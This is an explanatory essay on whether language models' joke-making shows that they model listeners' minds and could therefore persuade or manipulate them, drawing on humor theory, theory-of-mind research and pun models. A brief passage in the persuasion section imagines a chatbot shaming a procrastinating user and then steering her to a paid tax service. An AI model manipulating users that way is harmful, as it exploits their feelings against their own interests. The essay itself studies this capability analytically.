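# Humor production as evidence of audience modeling and persuasive capability in language models

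## The argument from jokes to persuasion, and the terms it uses

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write jokes on request and sometimes joke without being asked. A good joke depends on what its listener expects, so a model that is reliably funny may be keeping track of what people know and believe. A model that can do that might also be good at changing people's minds.

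A user might tell a chatbot that she alphabetized her spice rack last night to avoid starting her tax return, then ask half an hour later for help arranging her books by color. The model might reply, "Gladly. What's due this time?" That reply would make no sense to anyone who had not heard about the spice rack. This is situational humor, which a speaker makes on the spot from the current conversation. It is also unprompted humor, because the user did not ask for a joke. A stock joke, by contrast, works in any conversation. Undark's *AI Can Make You Laugh. But Can It Ever Be Truly Humorous?* (2025) gives the example of two fish in a tank, one of which says to the other, "You man the guns, I'll drive." The teller needs to know only that the listener understands both meanings of "tank".

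The reasoning that leads from the spice rack to persuasion has four steps:

1. A joke succeeds by upsetting a listener's expectations.
2. A speaker who succeeds reliably must represent those expectations.
3. That representation is a model of the listener's mind.
4. The speaker can use the same model to persuade or manipulate the listener.

Step 1 is an empirical claim about what amuses people, and most humor researchers accept some version of it, known as incongruity theory. *OpenMic* (2026), which describes a system for writing Chinese stand-up comedy, calls the incongruity a "controlled mismatch" between what the audience predicts and the interpretation that makes sense of the punchline. Step 2 is also empirical, despite the word "must", because some other process might get laughs just as often. Step 3 is mostly conceptual, because it depends on how much a representation has to do before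 it counts as a model of a mind. No experiment can settle that until somebody defines the term.

Step 4 is an empirical claim about transfer from one task to another, and it could be false even if the other three steps are true. The joke about the bookshelf needs one fact about the user, but persuading her to hire an accountant would probably require knowing more about her, such as what she has already heard about accountants and how much she values her money or her evenings.

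In *The Parallax View*, a paper on automatic joke generation, Veale (2026) states steps 2 and 3 almost outright. Veale writes that anyone who creates new jokes needs a sense of humor that mirrors the audience's, and that this requires the ability to imagine what others are thinking. Veale uses this as a premise for designing a joke generator and does not test it.

A related claim, older and more ambitious, is that humor is "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could master it only by having general, human-level intelligence. The idea took hold in the late 1990s, and the editors' preface to the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Computational Humor* (2025) still mentions humor as a potential test case for such intelligence. The linguist Salvatore Attardo had made the claim in print in 2001, but in the abstract for his keynote at the same workshop he called it an idea "to which I shamefully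 contributed". "It was a guess, let's be honest," Attardo (2025) wrote in the slides for the talk, *How many stochastic parrots does it take to change a lightbulb?*, and a wrong one, because systems that plainly lack general intelligence turned out to handle significant parts of recognizing and producing humor.

The four-step argument has a much narrower conclusion, since it treats humor as evidence of one ability rather than all of them. But it has the same form, working back from a funny output to what a person would have needed to produce it. Attardo's complaint about that form still applies, because the fact that users find an output funny does not explain how the system produced it.

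### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use them to predict or explain behavior. The standard test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 and which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith turned into the story of Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The tester then asks a child where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer "in the basket", the child has to go by what Sally believes instead of where the marble is. Children can do this by about the age of four, according to Leslie (1994).

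Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that a model can answer correctly by applying a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them", without attributing any belief to Sally. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of theory of mind than it seems. The researchers distinguish three abilities that the term "theory of mind" tends to blur together. Associative theory of mind maps cues to likely behavior. Causal theory of mind treats mental states as causes of behavior. Planning theory of mind uses that causal understanding in an interaction to find out what another person believes and wants, then choose actions that will change those beliefs and desires. The joke "What's due this time?" could come from a bare association between sudden tidying and procrastination. Persuading the user to start her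 tax return would require planning theory of mind if the speaker had to discover what she dreads about it and then address that.

Language models now pass standard versions of the task, and there is some evidence about how. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied mainly one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They copied the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, from one prompt into a closely matched one and measured how far the answer shifted. One group of heads affected the answer when a character's belief no longer matched the world. Largely the same heads affected it when a photograph no longer matched the scene it showed, and when a copied list in Python code kept its old values after the original changed. Across all heads, the pattern of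 effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with that for photographs and at 0.87 with that for code.

The researchers then adjusted these heads while the model worked on belief stories. An adjustment derived from the photograph prompts changed the answers about as strongly as one derived from the belief stories. So the model solves the Sally-Anne task at least partly with a general mechanism for tracking outdated records, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has machinery specific to beliefs. This makes step 3 harder to assert, because a joke-maker has to register a gap between what the listener expects and what is coming, and a general detector of such gaps might be enough. Whether such a detector counts as a "model of a mind" is a question of definition, and the answer may hardly matter for step 4 as long as the detector correctly identifies what the listener expects.

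Situational humor has one advantage over test questions as evidence, because a joke that fits the user shows adaptation that no question prompted. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) distinguishes "literal" theory of mind (predicting behavior from stated beliefs) from "functional" theory of mind (adapting to a partner in context), and reports that strength in the literal kind does not guarantee strength in the functional kind.

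It also has a weakness. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) argues that a good test must keep an agent's own mental state distinct from other people's. A chatbot receives the whole conversation as input, including the mention of the spice rack, so its reply might come from connecting two passages without attributing anything to the user.

### Whose expectations

Audience modeling means using information about what listeners know, believe, expect or like to choose what to say. It can be coarse or fine, and many jokes need only the coarse kind.

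| Level | What the speaker represents | A joke that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic audience model | What most people would expect or enjoy | The two fish in a tank |
| Model of a group | What a certain kind of listener knows or likes | A jab at harsh peer reviewers, told to graduate students |
| Listener-specific model | What this listener knows, believes or likes, updated as the conversation goes on | "What's due this time?" |
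| Nested beliefs | What the listener thinks the speaker thinks | A deadpan falsehood, funny only if the listener sees that the speaker knows it is false |

Joke research offers clear cases of the coarser levels. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026) sets out a procedure for interpreting humor in which a model infers "what a reasonable audience would expect next", rather than what a particular person would expect. Veale's joke generator works with groups and uses no facts about any actual reader. It has a language model rate, from 0 to 100, how offensive a joke would be to ardent fans of its target and then to fierce critics. The generator keeps the joke if the predicted rating for fans is higher than the one for critics by a set margin, initially 20 points.

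The best evidence on nested beliefs comes from games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. An employee with first-order beliefs predicts the employer from past choices. An employee with second-order beliefs also considers what the employer predicts the employee will do. In a separate game based on rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 played against algorithms that reasoned to different depths. It adjusted its own depth to the opponent and outscored the human participants. A 2025 model can therefore reason about nested beliefs, at least where the rules and payoffs are fixed. Teasing has no fixed payoffs, and a speaker who wants the user with the bookshelf to take the remark as friendly must anticipate what she will think it meant.

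The levels matter because different steps of the argument can rely on different ones. Steps 1 and 2 need only a generic model, such as the knowledge that most people expect the fish to be in an aquarium. If the worry in step 4 is that a system will find the one appeal that works on a particular person, that step needs a listener-specific model, and success with any number of stock jokes would not establish that the system has one. Coarser models can still help a persuader, as they do in advertising.

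### Other explanations for a funny output

Developers build a chatbot's language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text. It assigns a probability *p* to each possible next word or word fragment, given the words so far, and training adjusts the model to minimize the average surprisal, −log *p*, of the words that actually follow. Surprisal is higher for less expected words. In the second stage, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a preference model to predict which reply people will choose, then adjust the language model toward replies that the preference model scores highly. Either stage could produce humor. The training text contains many jokes, so predicting it well includes predicting punchlines, and people who enjoy a witty reply will tend to choose it.

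Both stages can also work against humor. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) observe in *Who's Laughing Now?* that an objective of producing likely text conflicts with the incongruity that jokes depend on. The conflict is probably only partial, because a punchline that surprises a listener may be predictable to a model trained on thousands of similar jokes. Veale argues that the second stage, which tunes models to be helpful and polite, makes their jokes bland. Neither stage requires the model to learn anything about the individual it will later talk to.

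This leaves several ways to be funny without modeling the listener, the simplest of which is memory. According to the University of Bern's *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?*, a model's training text supplies millions of punchlines and variations on every classic structure. Attardo's slides cite a 2023 study by Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting in which more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were the same 25 jokes. That was an early system, but the problem persisted. In one of Veale's experiments, a human judge rated 19.3% of a model's jokes as new and moderately funny, and another 11.3% as existing jokes that the model had remembered or slightly reworked. Memory explains the fish-in-the-tank example well but the bookshelf example poorly.

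Models can also imitate comic styles. Veale's keynote abstract for the 2025 workshop describes chatbots as skilled at picking up the cadences of famous comics but rather poor at short jokes that depend on tight logic. In *HumorSkills*, Kim and Chilton gave a model the style of a group, young Instagram users, by fine-tuning it on just 80 popular image captions. Even the bookshelf joke might owe something to imitation, since referring back to an earlier remark is an old comic device that a model could apply to any remark available.

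Selection from many attempts is another problem, because readers who see only the selected jokes will overrate the writer. Kim and Chilton's system writes 30 captions for an image, and a second model ranks them and returns five. Veale's generator produced 2,658 jokes to yield a set of 1,000. How much this weakens step 2 depends on who chooses. If a person picks the jokes, the knowledge of the audience is that person's, a point Kim and Chilton make about a live comedy study in which comedians selected and performed GPT-4's material. If a model picks them, some audience modeling may still occur, but in the ranking rather than the writing.

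The last rival explanation, and the hardest to exclude, is that the system models a generic audience rather than this particular listener. Most people who had made the same confession about the spice rack would smile at "What's due this time?", so the system could have combined one remembered remark with a general sense of what people find funny. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to vary the listener's knowledge or tastes and see whether the jokes change to suit them.

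### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the use of communication to change what someone believes or does. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often with the aim hidden. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which the goals are transparent and the evidence has to withstand the listener's scrutiny.

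Sources disagree about what counts as manipulation. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behavior in models, defines it as covert. Yet the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* include nagging and threatening to sulk, and neither is hidden from its target. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) reports that some philosophers define manipulation as trickery and others as pressure short of coercion, and that each account covers only some of the clear cases. It is therefore more accurate to say that manipulation often has a hidden aim than that it always does.

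A system can use the same knowledge of a listener to influence them honestly or dishonestly. A chatbot that has noticed that a user puts off her taxes could tell her the filing deadline and the penalty for missing it. It could also suggest that a competent adult would have finished by now, then recommend a paid tax service while she feels bad about herself. Step 4 is a claim about capability, so evidence for it would not show which of these a system is inclined to do. A poor sense of humor would not be reassuring either, since Moore and colleagues found that a model can persuade people without planning theory of mind.

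## What theories of humor say a joke-maker must know about the listener

Step 2 of the argument claims that a reliably funny speaker must represent the listener's expectations. Most theories of humor are about the listener rather than the speaker, but they still bear on this claim. Each implies conditions that a joke has to meet, and a speaker can meet some of those conditions without knowing much about the listener.

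Two of the oldest theories are of little use here. Superiority theory traces laughter to feeling superior to someone else, and relief theory to the release of pent-up energy. Both deal with the experience of amusement more than with how a joke works, and Loakman and colleagues note that neither is easy to express in linguistic or computational terms.

### Incongruity and resolution

In 1972 the psychologist Jerry Suls divided joke appreciation into two stages. First, the listener predicts how the setup will continue, and the punchline contradicts the prediction. She then searches for what Suls called a cognitive rule, "a logical proposition, a definition, or a fact of experience", that makes the punchline follow from the setup. She laughs if she finds one and is puzzled otherwise.

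In one of Suls's examples, a jury acquits a man named O'Riley of armed robbery. "Wonderful," says O'Riley, "does that mean I can keep the money?" According to Suls, the listener has predicted that O'Riley will ask whether he can go. Ritchie (1999), in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*, objects that no evidence supports such an exact prediction, and that the listener might equally have expected "Thank you". If Ritchie is right, the maker of this joke needs only a rough idea of how people respond to an acquittal. Almost every adult knows the fact that resolves the joke, which is that juries sometimes free the guilty.

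Other jokes depend on knowledge that fewer people have. Ritchie quotes a British sports journalist's line, "Kevin Keegan isn't fit to lace George Best's drinks", and adds a footnote for readers who don't follow football. Best was the more gifted player and drank heavily, and fans say a poor player isn't fit to lace a better one's boots. A listener who doesn't know all of this will probably miss the joke, so the teller has to judge whether the listener is likely to know it.

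Ritchie distinguishes Suls's model from a similar one, which he calls surprise disambiguation. In that model the setup has two meanings, the listener notices only the more obvious one, and the punchline forces her to find the other. The joke about two fish in a tank fits this pattern, but the O'Riley joke does not, because nothing in its setup is ambiguous. A joke-maker needs only a generic audience model to write the fish joke.

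Ritchie's main criticism of surprise disambiguation is that every step except the last, the humorous effect, would describe an ordinary misunderstanding equally well. He argues that Suls's model has a similar gap. People often mishear or misread something, notice that it makes no sense and work out what it meant, without laughing. A speaker could therefore predict a listener's expectations perfectly and still produce remarks that only confuse her for a moment. To be funny, the speaker must also know which clashes amuse people.

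### Opposed scripts

Victor Raskin's script theory, published in 1985, defines incongruity as a property of the text. A script is what people know about a familiar kind of thing or event, such as eating in a restaurant. A text is a joke if it is at least partly compatible with two scripts and those scripts are opposed in a particular way. *Jokes and the instantiation of conflicting scripts* (2007) gives Raskin's one-liner in which the first thing that "strikes" a stranger in New York is a big car. The sentence fits both a script in which the city impresses a tourist and a script in which a car hits the tourist.

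Attardo and Raskin expanded this in 1991 into the General Theory of Verbal Humor, which describes a joke by six "knowledge resources".

| Knowledge resource | What it covers | In the New York joke |
|---|---|---|
| Script opposition | The two scripts that clash | Impressing a tourist and hitting one |
| Logical mechanism | The device that connects them | The double meaning of "strikes" |
| Situation | The people, places and objects involved | A visitor in New York |
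| Target | Whoever the joke is at the expense of | Nobody, or perhaps the city's drivers |
| Narrative strategy | The form of the joke | A one-sentence observation |
| Language | The exact wording | "Strikes" rather than "impresses" |

None of the six describes the listener. A writer could decide all of them by working on the text alone, as long as the listener knows both scripts. Raskin did distinguish scripts that are general knowledge from those known only to a restricted group or a single individual. The New York joke uses only general knowledge. To write a joke built on one person's private script, a writer would need to know at least one fact about that person.

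According to *Oppositions, overlaps, and ontologies*, script theory does not adequately define script opposition or overlap, and the two together are not enough to identify a joke. Morreall, in *Verbal humor without switching scripts and without non-bona fide communication*, argues that the theory works well for prepared, fictional jokes but not for all verbal humor. The theory requires the speaker to switch from sincere communication to joke-telling. "What's due this time?" is hard to fit to that requirement because it is a joke and may also be a real question. Script theory therefore offers the least guidance on situational humor, the kind most relevant to audience modeling.

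### Benign violations

Thomas Veatch points out in *Raskin's theory of verbal humor* that Raskin's typical oppositions, such as life and death, violence and nonviolence, or good and bad, all have moral and emotional content. Veatch's own theory was a forerunner of benign violation theory, which Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren put forward in 2010. They proposed that people laugh when something violates their sense of how things ought to be but also seems harmless to them. A violation can seem harmless because another norm permits it, or because the person is only weakly committed to the norm it breaks or feels distant from the violation.

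Under benign violation theory, the joke-maker has to know what the listener values and how much, as well as what she expects. In one of McGraw and Warren's experiments, people read about a church that raffled off a Hummer, a very large SUV. Non-churchgoers were more likely than churchgoers to find this amusing. Both groups presumably knew that churches do not normally give away such cars, so different expectations would not explain the result. However, knowing whether the listener goes to church would be enough to anticipate the difference, without a listener-specific model.

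Other influences are harder for a speaker to anticipate. *Glossary to the Humor Transaction Schema* (Milner Davis and Hofmann, 2023) lists the listener's mood and physical state, the place, the people present and whether the listener has been drinking. A chatbot that receives only text can observe almost none of these.

Benign violation theory requires a joke-maker to know more of what a persuader would want to know than the other theories do. A speaker who can tell which norms a listener cares about, and which she holds loosely, knows something about how to appeal to her. Knowing which meaning of "tank" she will think of first, as a joke-maker might need to for a pun, is much less useful for persuasion.

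### Mistaken beliefs and shared knowledge

*Inside Jokes*, a 2011 book by Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams, describes humor as the discovery of a mistake. According to The Creativity Post's *The Science of Expectation*, the book starts from the premise that the brain simplifies the world by constantly making assumptions, and mirth is the reward for catching the wrong ones. For the discovery to be funny, the mistaken belief must have entered the person's thinking without her stopping to consider it, and she must have been committed to it. The discovery must also not upset her much.

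In the fish joke, the covert belief is that the tank is an aquarium. The joke does not state this, and few listeners would notice that they assume it. The situation resembles the Sally-Anne task, because the teller knows what the tank is and relies on the listener having a false belief about it. Step 3 looks more natural under this account of humor than under any of the others.

But as with that task, the teller may need only a general rule, such as that fish in a tank are nearly always in an aquarium. The only thing the teller must know about the individual listener is whether she has heard the joke before, because if she has, she no longer makes the mistake.

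In their encryption theory, published in 2008, Thomas Flamson and Clark Barrett focus on what the speaker and listener have in common rather than on the listener's mistakes. They compare a joke to an encrypted message because it leaves something unstated that only a listener with the right background knowledge, the key, can supply. Her laughter shows that she has this knowledge, so both people know that they share it, and perhaps the attitudes that go with it.

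A speaker may not need to know what the listener knows before making an obscure reference, because the speaker can make it and see who laughs. A new employee who mentions a cult television series at lunch will soon discover which colleagues watch it. Here the speaker models the listeners only after making the joke. This suggests a different connection between humor and persuasion from the one in step 4, since a speaker could use jokes to learn about a listener and then use that information to persuade them.

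### Formal models of puns

Several researchers have turned parts of these theories into formulas, nearly always for puns, because a pun has few possible meanings. A punchline should have high surprisal, but so does a word picked at random, so a formula also has to capture the resolution. He, Peng and Liang (2019) observe in *Pun Generation with Surprise* that language models do not distinguish creative text from nonsense.

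Kao, Levy and Goodman (2013), in *The Funny Thing About Incongruity*, began with a model of how a reader understands a sentence such as "The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out." Given the content words *w*, the reader infers the topic *m*, which is either "hare" or "hair". For each word she also infers whether it relates to the topic or is there for other reasons. If *f* stands for the set of words that relate to the topic, then

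P(*m*, *f* | *w*) = P(*m* | *w*) × P(*f* | *m*, *w*).

Each factor on the right gives one measure. Ambiguity is the entropy of the first:

ambiguity = −Σ P(*m* | *w*) log P(*m* | *w*), summed over the two meanings.

It is 0 when only one meaning is plausible and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, when both are equally likely. Distinctiveness comes from the second factor. If F₁ is the distribution over relevant words when the topic is "hare", and F₂ the distribution when it is "hair", then

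distinctiveness = D(F₁‖F₂) + D(F₂‖F₁),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is high when different words support the two meanings, as "magician" supports "hare" and "pulled" supports "hair".

Four of their sentences show why a pun needs both. The funniness ratings are standardized, so zero is roughly average.

| Sentence | Ambiguity | Distinctiveness | Funniness |
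|---|---|---|---|
| The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out. | 0.57 | 3.41 | 1.71 |
| The professor got so mad he pulled his hare out. | 0.58 | 2.70 | 0.33 |
| The hare ran rapidly through the fields. | 0.06 | 2.79 | −0.40 |
| Most people have lots of hair on their heads. | 0.00 | 3.92 | −0.34 |

Replacing the magician with a professor leaves the ambiguity almost unchanged but removes the word that supported "hare" and, with it, most of the humor. The last sentence has the highest distinctiveness of the four, but nobody would think it was about hares.

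*A Computational Model of Linguistic Humor in Puns* (Kao, Levy and Goodman, 2015) found that the two measures together accounted for 14.5% of the variation in funniness across all 235 sentences tested. That share is modest, and much of it reflects the difference between puns and ordinary sentences. Among puns alone, distinctiveness separated the exceptionally funny ones from the mediocre.

He and colleagues added the order in which a reader meets the two meanings. In their example, a patient who has swallowed food coloring says, "I feel like I've dyed a little inside." The nearby words lead the reader to expect "died", while the food coloring, mentioned earlier, supports "dyed". For a pun word *p*, the word *a* that the reader expected and a context *c*, they define

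S(*c*) = −log [P(*p* | *c*) / P(*a* | *c*)].

The pun score is based on the surprisal of "dyed" minus the surprisal of "died". S_local is this difference calculated from the two words on either side, and S_global is the difference calculated from the whole sentence. The score is S_local / S_global, or −1 if either value is negative. A good pun should score high, because "dyed" is very odd next to its neighbors and much less odd in the whole sentence.

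To test the score, He and colleagues compared puns with versions that restored the expected word, such as "divine intervention" for "bovine intervention" in a sentence about a cow. The score correlated with funniness at 0.48, while ambiguity, distinctiveness and general unusualness had no significant correlation. Within a set of 33 puns, however, the score did not reliably predict which were funnier, so it is better at identifying puns than at ranking them. Only distinctiveness reliably predicted funniness within that set, with a correlation of 0.41.

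*Jokes Aside* (De Ponte, 2026) applied a newer technique, embeddings, to jokes with double meanings. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For jokes of the form "I like my ice like I like my dreams, crushed", De Ponte measured how close "crushed" is to "ice", how close it is to "dreams", and how far apart "crushed ice" and "crushed dreams" are. A fourth measure, symmetry, is the difference between the first two and is near zero when both meanings fit equally well.

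These measures predicted ratings poorly. The best classifier was right 57.1% of the time on one set of jokes, compared with 61.5% for a 2019 system based on simpler word counts, and it did worse on two other sets. De Ponte notes that the highest-rated jokes nearly all had symmetry close to zero, and suggests symmetry may be necessary for a good joke but not sufficient. The evidence for this is thin, because in one of the three sets only 14 of 263 jokes fell into the top two rating classes, and a group that small would probably span a narrower range than the rest by chance.

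One of De Ponte's explanations for the failure is that some of the jokes depend on knowing a celebrity. For example, one joke answers a question about Batman skipping church with "Christian Bale." A listener who does not know that Bale played Batman will not find it funny, whatever the distances are. None of these formulas includes a term for what a particular listener knows. Kao and colleagues took word frequencies from the web and had 200 people rate how closely pairs of words were related, so their model represents an average reader.

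Modeling an average reader is reasonable if the aim is to predict average ratings. About 25 people rated each sentence in Kao and colleagues' study, enough for individual differences to average out. When Kao and colleagues split their raters into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.83. But in He and colleagues' study, individual raters' scores correlated at only about 0.3. Some of the differences between individual raters are surely noise, but the rest are matters of taste and knowledge that a generic audience model cannot capture.

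### One punchline, two listeners

The surprisal formula can represent an individual listener if the context includes what she knows. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the user's brother sits down next to her just before the chatbot makes its joke about the bookshelf, "Gladly. What's due this time?", and they both read it.

On first reading the reply has a probability of 1/64 for both of them, so its surprisal is −log₂(1/64) = 6 bits. The user then remembers the spice rack and the tax return. Given that background, the reply has a probability of 1/4 and a surprisal of 2 bits. The drop is

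log₂ [(1/4) / (1/64)] = log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

Her brother has never heard about the spice rack, so for him the surprisal stays at 6 bits instead of dropping, and there is no joke. *What's in a pun?* makes the more general point that whether something is incongruous depends partly on what the individual knows.

Timing matters as well. If the user had been thinking about the spice rack when she read the reply, the reply's surprisal would have been only 2 bits from the start, leaving little to resolve. The background fact has to be something she knows but does not have in mind. A speaker could judge this by following her attention closely, or could rely on the rule that people are seldom still thinking about what they said half an hour ago.

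The example also shows when a speaker does not need to know about the individual listener. If a fraction *q* of an audience knows the necessary fact, the average drop is 4*q* bits. For the two meanings of "tank", *q* might be 0.95, so the average drop would be 3.8 bits, and learning about any one listener would add almost nothing. For the spice rack, *q* is close to zero, so the joke will almost always fail unless the speaker picks the right person. Knowing about a particular listener helps most when she knows a fact that few other people know.

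Ritchie's objection also applies to surprisal, since a drop in surprisal does not guarantee a laugh. A passenger may find an empty station odd until she remembers that there is a strike. Her surprisal then falls, just as the user's does, but she may not find anything funny.

### Meeting the conditions without a model of the listener

He and colleagues' pun generator shows that a program can make puns using only statistics about ordinary text. To make a pun on "hare" and "hair", it retrieves a sentence containing "hair" from a large collection of books and swaps in "hare". It then replaces a word near the beginning with one related to hares, such as "greyhound". One result was a greyhound that "stopped to get a hare cut". The program was not trained on a set of puns, and it has no representation of a reader.

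People judged 31.4% of the program's sentences to be puns, compared with 9.2% for an earlier neural system and 78.9% for human experts. Its average funniness was 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.0 for the experts. Some of its failures were ungrammatical or absurd, including one in which butter wants to know who two girls are. The experiment shows that a program can deliberately create an incongruity and its resolution without any model of a particular listener, but not that text statistics are enough for good jokes. *A Unified Framework for Pun Generation with Humor Principles* (2022) later combined ambiguity, distinctiveness and surprise in a single generator, again starting from properties of the text.

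A program can make jokes without even using text statistics. In the 1990s Kim Binsted wrote one that produced punning riddles from templates, including one that asks what to call a murderer with fiber and answers "a cereal killer". *Machine humour* (Binsted, 1996) takes its epigraph from the android Lal in *Star Trek*: "So without understanding humor, I have somehow mastered it." Templates do produce recognizable jokes, though "mastered" is too strong a word for this.

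One could object that text statistics are a kind of audience model. The phrase "died a little inside" has a high probability because many people write it, and people who have often read it will expect it. A language model that has learned such probabilities therefore has a generic audience model. On this view, step 2 holds in a weak form. The speaker represents expectations, but nothing so far requires it to represent them as anyone's, so step 3 remains a question of definition.

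Another shortcut for people is to test a joke on themselves. *Mental models, humorous texts and humour evaluation* defines humor as speakers' deliberate manipulation of their own mental models of a situation, which they then present to others in an incongruous form. A comedian can distort her own view of airports, notice that the result amuses her and expect it to amuse others who fly. This works as long as the audience resembles her. A language model might do something similar by treating whatever it assigns a low probability as surprising to the listener, but its training on so much text makes it a poor stand-in for that listener.

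### Jokes that depend on a particular listener

Jokes that people make up on the spot test these shortcuts most. *Mental models, humorous texts and humour evaluation* separates canned jokes and riddles from humor that speakers construct in the current situation, such as irony, retorts, teasing and banter. Callbacks and in-jokes belong in the second group because they also depend on what particular people share. All of these forms seem to require knowledge of the listener, but the amount varies.

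A callback works only if the listener was there for the earlier remark and remembers it. A model can assume this in a private chat, but not after someone else joins. If the user's brother took over the keyboard and said so, a model that kept track of its listener would drop the joke about the spice rack or explain it, while one that was only reusing earlier text would make the joke anyway.

In-jokes depend on knowledge the listener already has, often from a job, a hobby or a family. A speaker can infer some of it from vocabulary. A user who complains about "reviewer 2" has probably submitted papers to academic journals, so a joke about peer review is a safe choice. The speaker needs only a model of the group and one cue that she belongs to it. A joke about the committee she described last week also requires knowledge about her as an individual. Recognizing that her new colleague would not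 get that joke further requires the speaker to distinguish what the colleague knows from what she knows.

Teasing is riskier because the joke is about the listener. According to benign violation theory, the speaker has to find something wrong enough to be funny that the listener doesn't mind hearing. People's tolerance for teasing varies greatly. Milner Davis and Hofmann describe gelotophobia, a fear of being laughed at, which leads people to take most humor as hostile whatever the speaker intended. Other people enjoy being the butt of a joke. Teasing many users successfully would be good evidence of a listener-specific model, though a cautious speaker could do fairly well by following a simple rule and teasing people only about things they have already joked about themselves. "What's due this time?" fits that rule if the user told the story of the spice rack as a joke.

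Irony can depend on nested beliefs, such as what the listener believes the speaker knows, though often the facts make the speaker's meaning obvious to everyone. If a chatbot says it was up all night with a toothache, nearly any user will know that it has no teeth. But if a user has missed three deadlines and the chatbot says, "You've always been so punctual," she will take this as a joke only if she realizes that the chatbot knows about the deadlines. If she thinks it doesn't know, she may hear a sincere and embarrassing compliment. To choose that line well, the chatbot has to consider what this particular user believes it knows, and the average reader's expectations would be of little help.

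## Studies linking humor to understanding other minds in children and adults

If making jokes requires a model of the listener's mind, people who understand others better should also tend to make better jokes. Psychologists can test this by measuring both abilities in the same people. However, most have tested whether people understand jokes, while the four-step argument is about making them. The best evidence on joke-making comes from watching children play.

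### Children joking with siblings and classmates

In *"A Pirate Goes Nee-Nor-Nee-Nor!" Humor With Siblings in Middle Childhood*, Paine, Hashmi and colleagues (2022) filmed 110 first-born children, nearly seven years old on average, playing dress-up with their younger siblings for five minutes. The researchers marked each moment of laughter and sorted the humor that caused it into seven categories, including wordplay, silly sounds and playful teasing. About three-quarters of the children joked at least once.

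The researchers predicted that children who joked more would do better on a second-order false-belief task, which is similar to the Sally-Anne task but harder. In the task's story, Nick tucks his teddy into bed and leaves the room. Alex moves it to a cupboard without realizing that Nick is watching. The child must say where Alex thinks Nick will look for the teddy. Of the 108 children who took the test, 42 passed. The researchers did not find the predicted link, either for humor overall or for any single category of humor.

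The researchers did find some weaker links. Children who made more silly sounds were slightly better at recognizing emotions (a correlation of 0.22). Children who teased more were more likely to mention what toy figures thought or knew when they played alone (0.26), even after accounting for how talkative each child was. But the researchers compared eight humor scores, including the total, with three measures of social understanding. Among those 24 correlations, about one would look significant by chance even if none were real.

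*Humorous peer play and social understanding in childhood* (Paine, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) is a later study of 121 children aged five to seven. The researchers watched each child play with one or two classmates and a toy zoo for about 15 minutes. The children also took three tests. In the first, they watched clips from a silent comedy and explained the characters' actions, such as why a driver locked Harold in his van (he didn't know Harold was there). In the second, they described cartoons of two moving triangles, and the researchers counted how often each child mentioned thoughts, wishes or feelings. In the third, they watched pairs of videos and judged from people's reactions who was getting a present and who was being told off.

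| Test | Correlation with all humor | Correlation with playful teasing |
|---|---|---|
| Silent films | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Triangles | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Reactions | 0.09 | −0.04 |

Only the 0.20 and the 0.35 are statistically significant. The link between humor and the triangles test remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, vocabulary and play partner. The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.20 means one measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The triangles test also measures how readily children talk about minds more than how accurately they read them, because triangles have no real desires for a child to misjudge.

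Who a child was playing with mattered far more. Children in the same group joked at similar rates, and this similarity accounted for 42.8% of the variation in how much they joked. A child who jokes more with a giggly friend may be adapting to the audience or just copying the friend.

Teasing is the most interesting result because it was associated with at least one measure of understanding other minds in both studies. This would make sense if a child who teases has to judge what the other child will tolerate. But teasing had no link with the second-order task in the first study or with two of the three tests in the second, so the evidence is only suggestive.

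Neither study measured how funny the children were. The first counted something as humor even if only the joker laughed, and the second counted a child chanting "there's so much meat meat meat meat meat!" whether or not anyone laughed. Step 2 is about speakers who reliably amuse other people, but a child can chant like this without considering the listener.

It is also unclear whether children need to understand other minds in order to joke, or come to understand them partly through joking. Paine and colleagues cite research in which parents' reports of their young children's humor predicted the children's social understanding six months later, but early social understanding did not predict later humor. Joking may therefore help children learn about other minds by showing them what makes people laugh and what upsets them.

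Children also seem to produce some kinds of humor before they pass tests of understanding them. According to *Playing with Expectations*, most experiments find that children don't understand irony until they are five or six. Yet younger children at home make remarks that would count as ironic from an adult. Perhaps the experiments underestimate young children, or perhaps an ironic-sounding remark takes less understanding than it seems to. It is similarly unclear how much understanding a chatbot needs to make an ironic remark.

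### Understanding jokes about minds

Studies of humor comprehension usually compare jokes that depend on what a character thinks with jokes that don't, so they test whether people understand the characters' minds. Someone drawing a cartoon also has to consider the reader, which these studies do not test.

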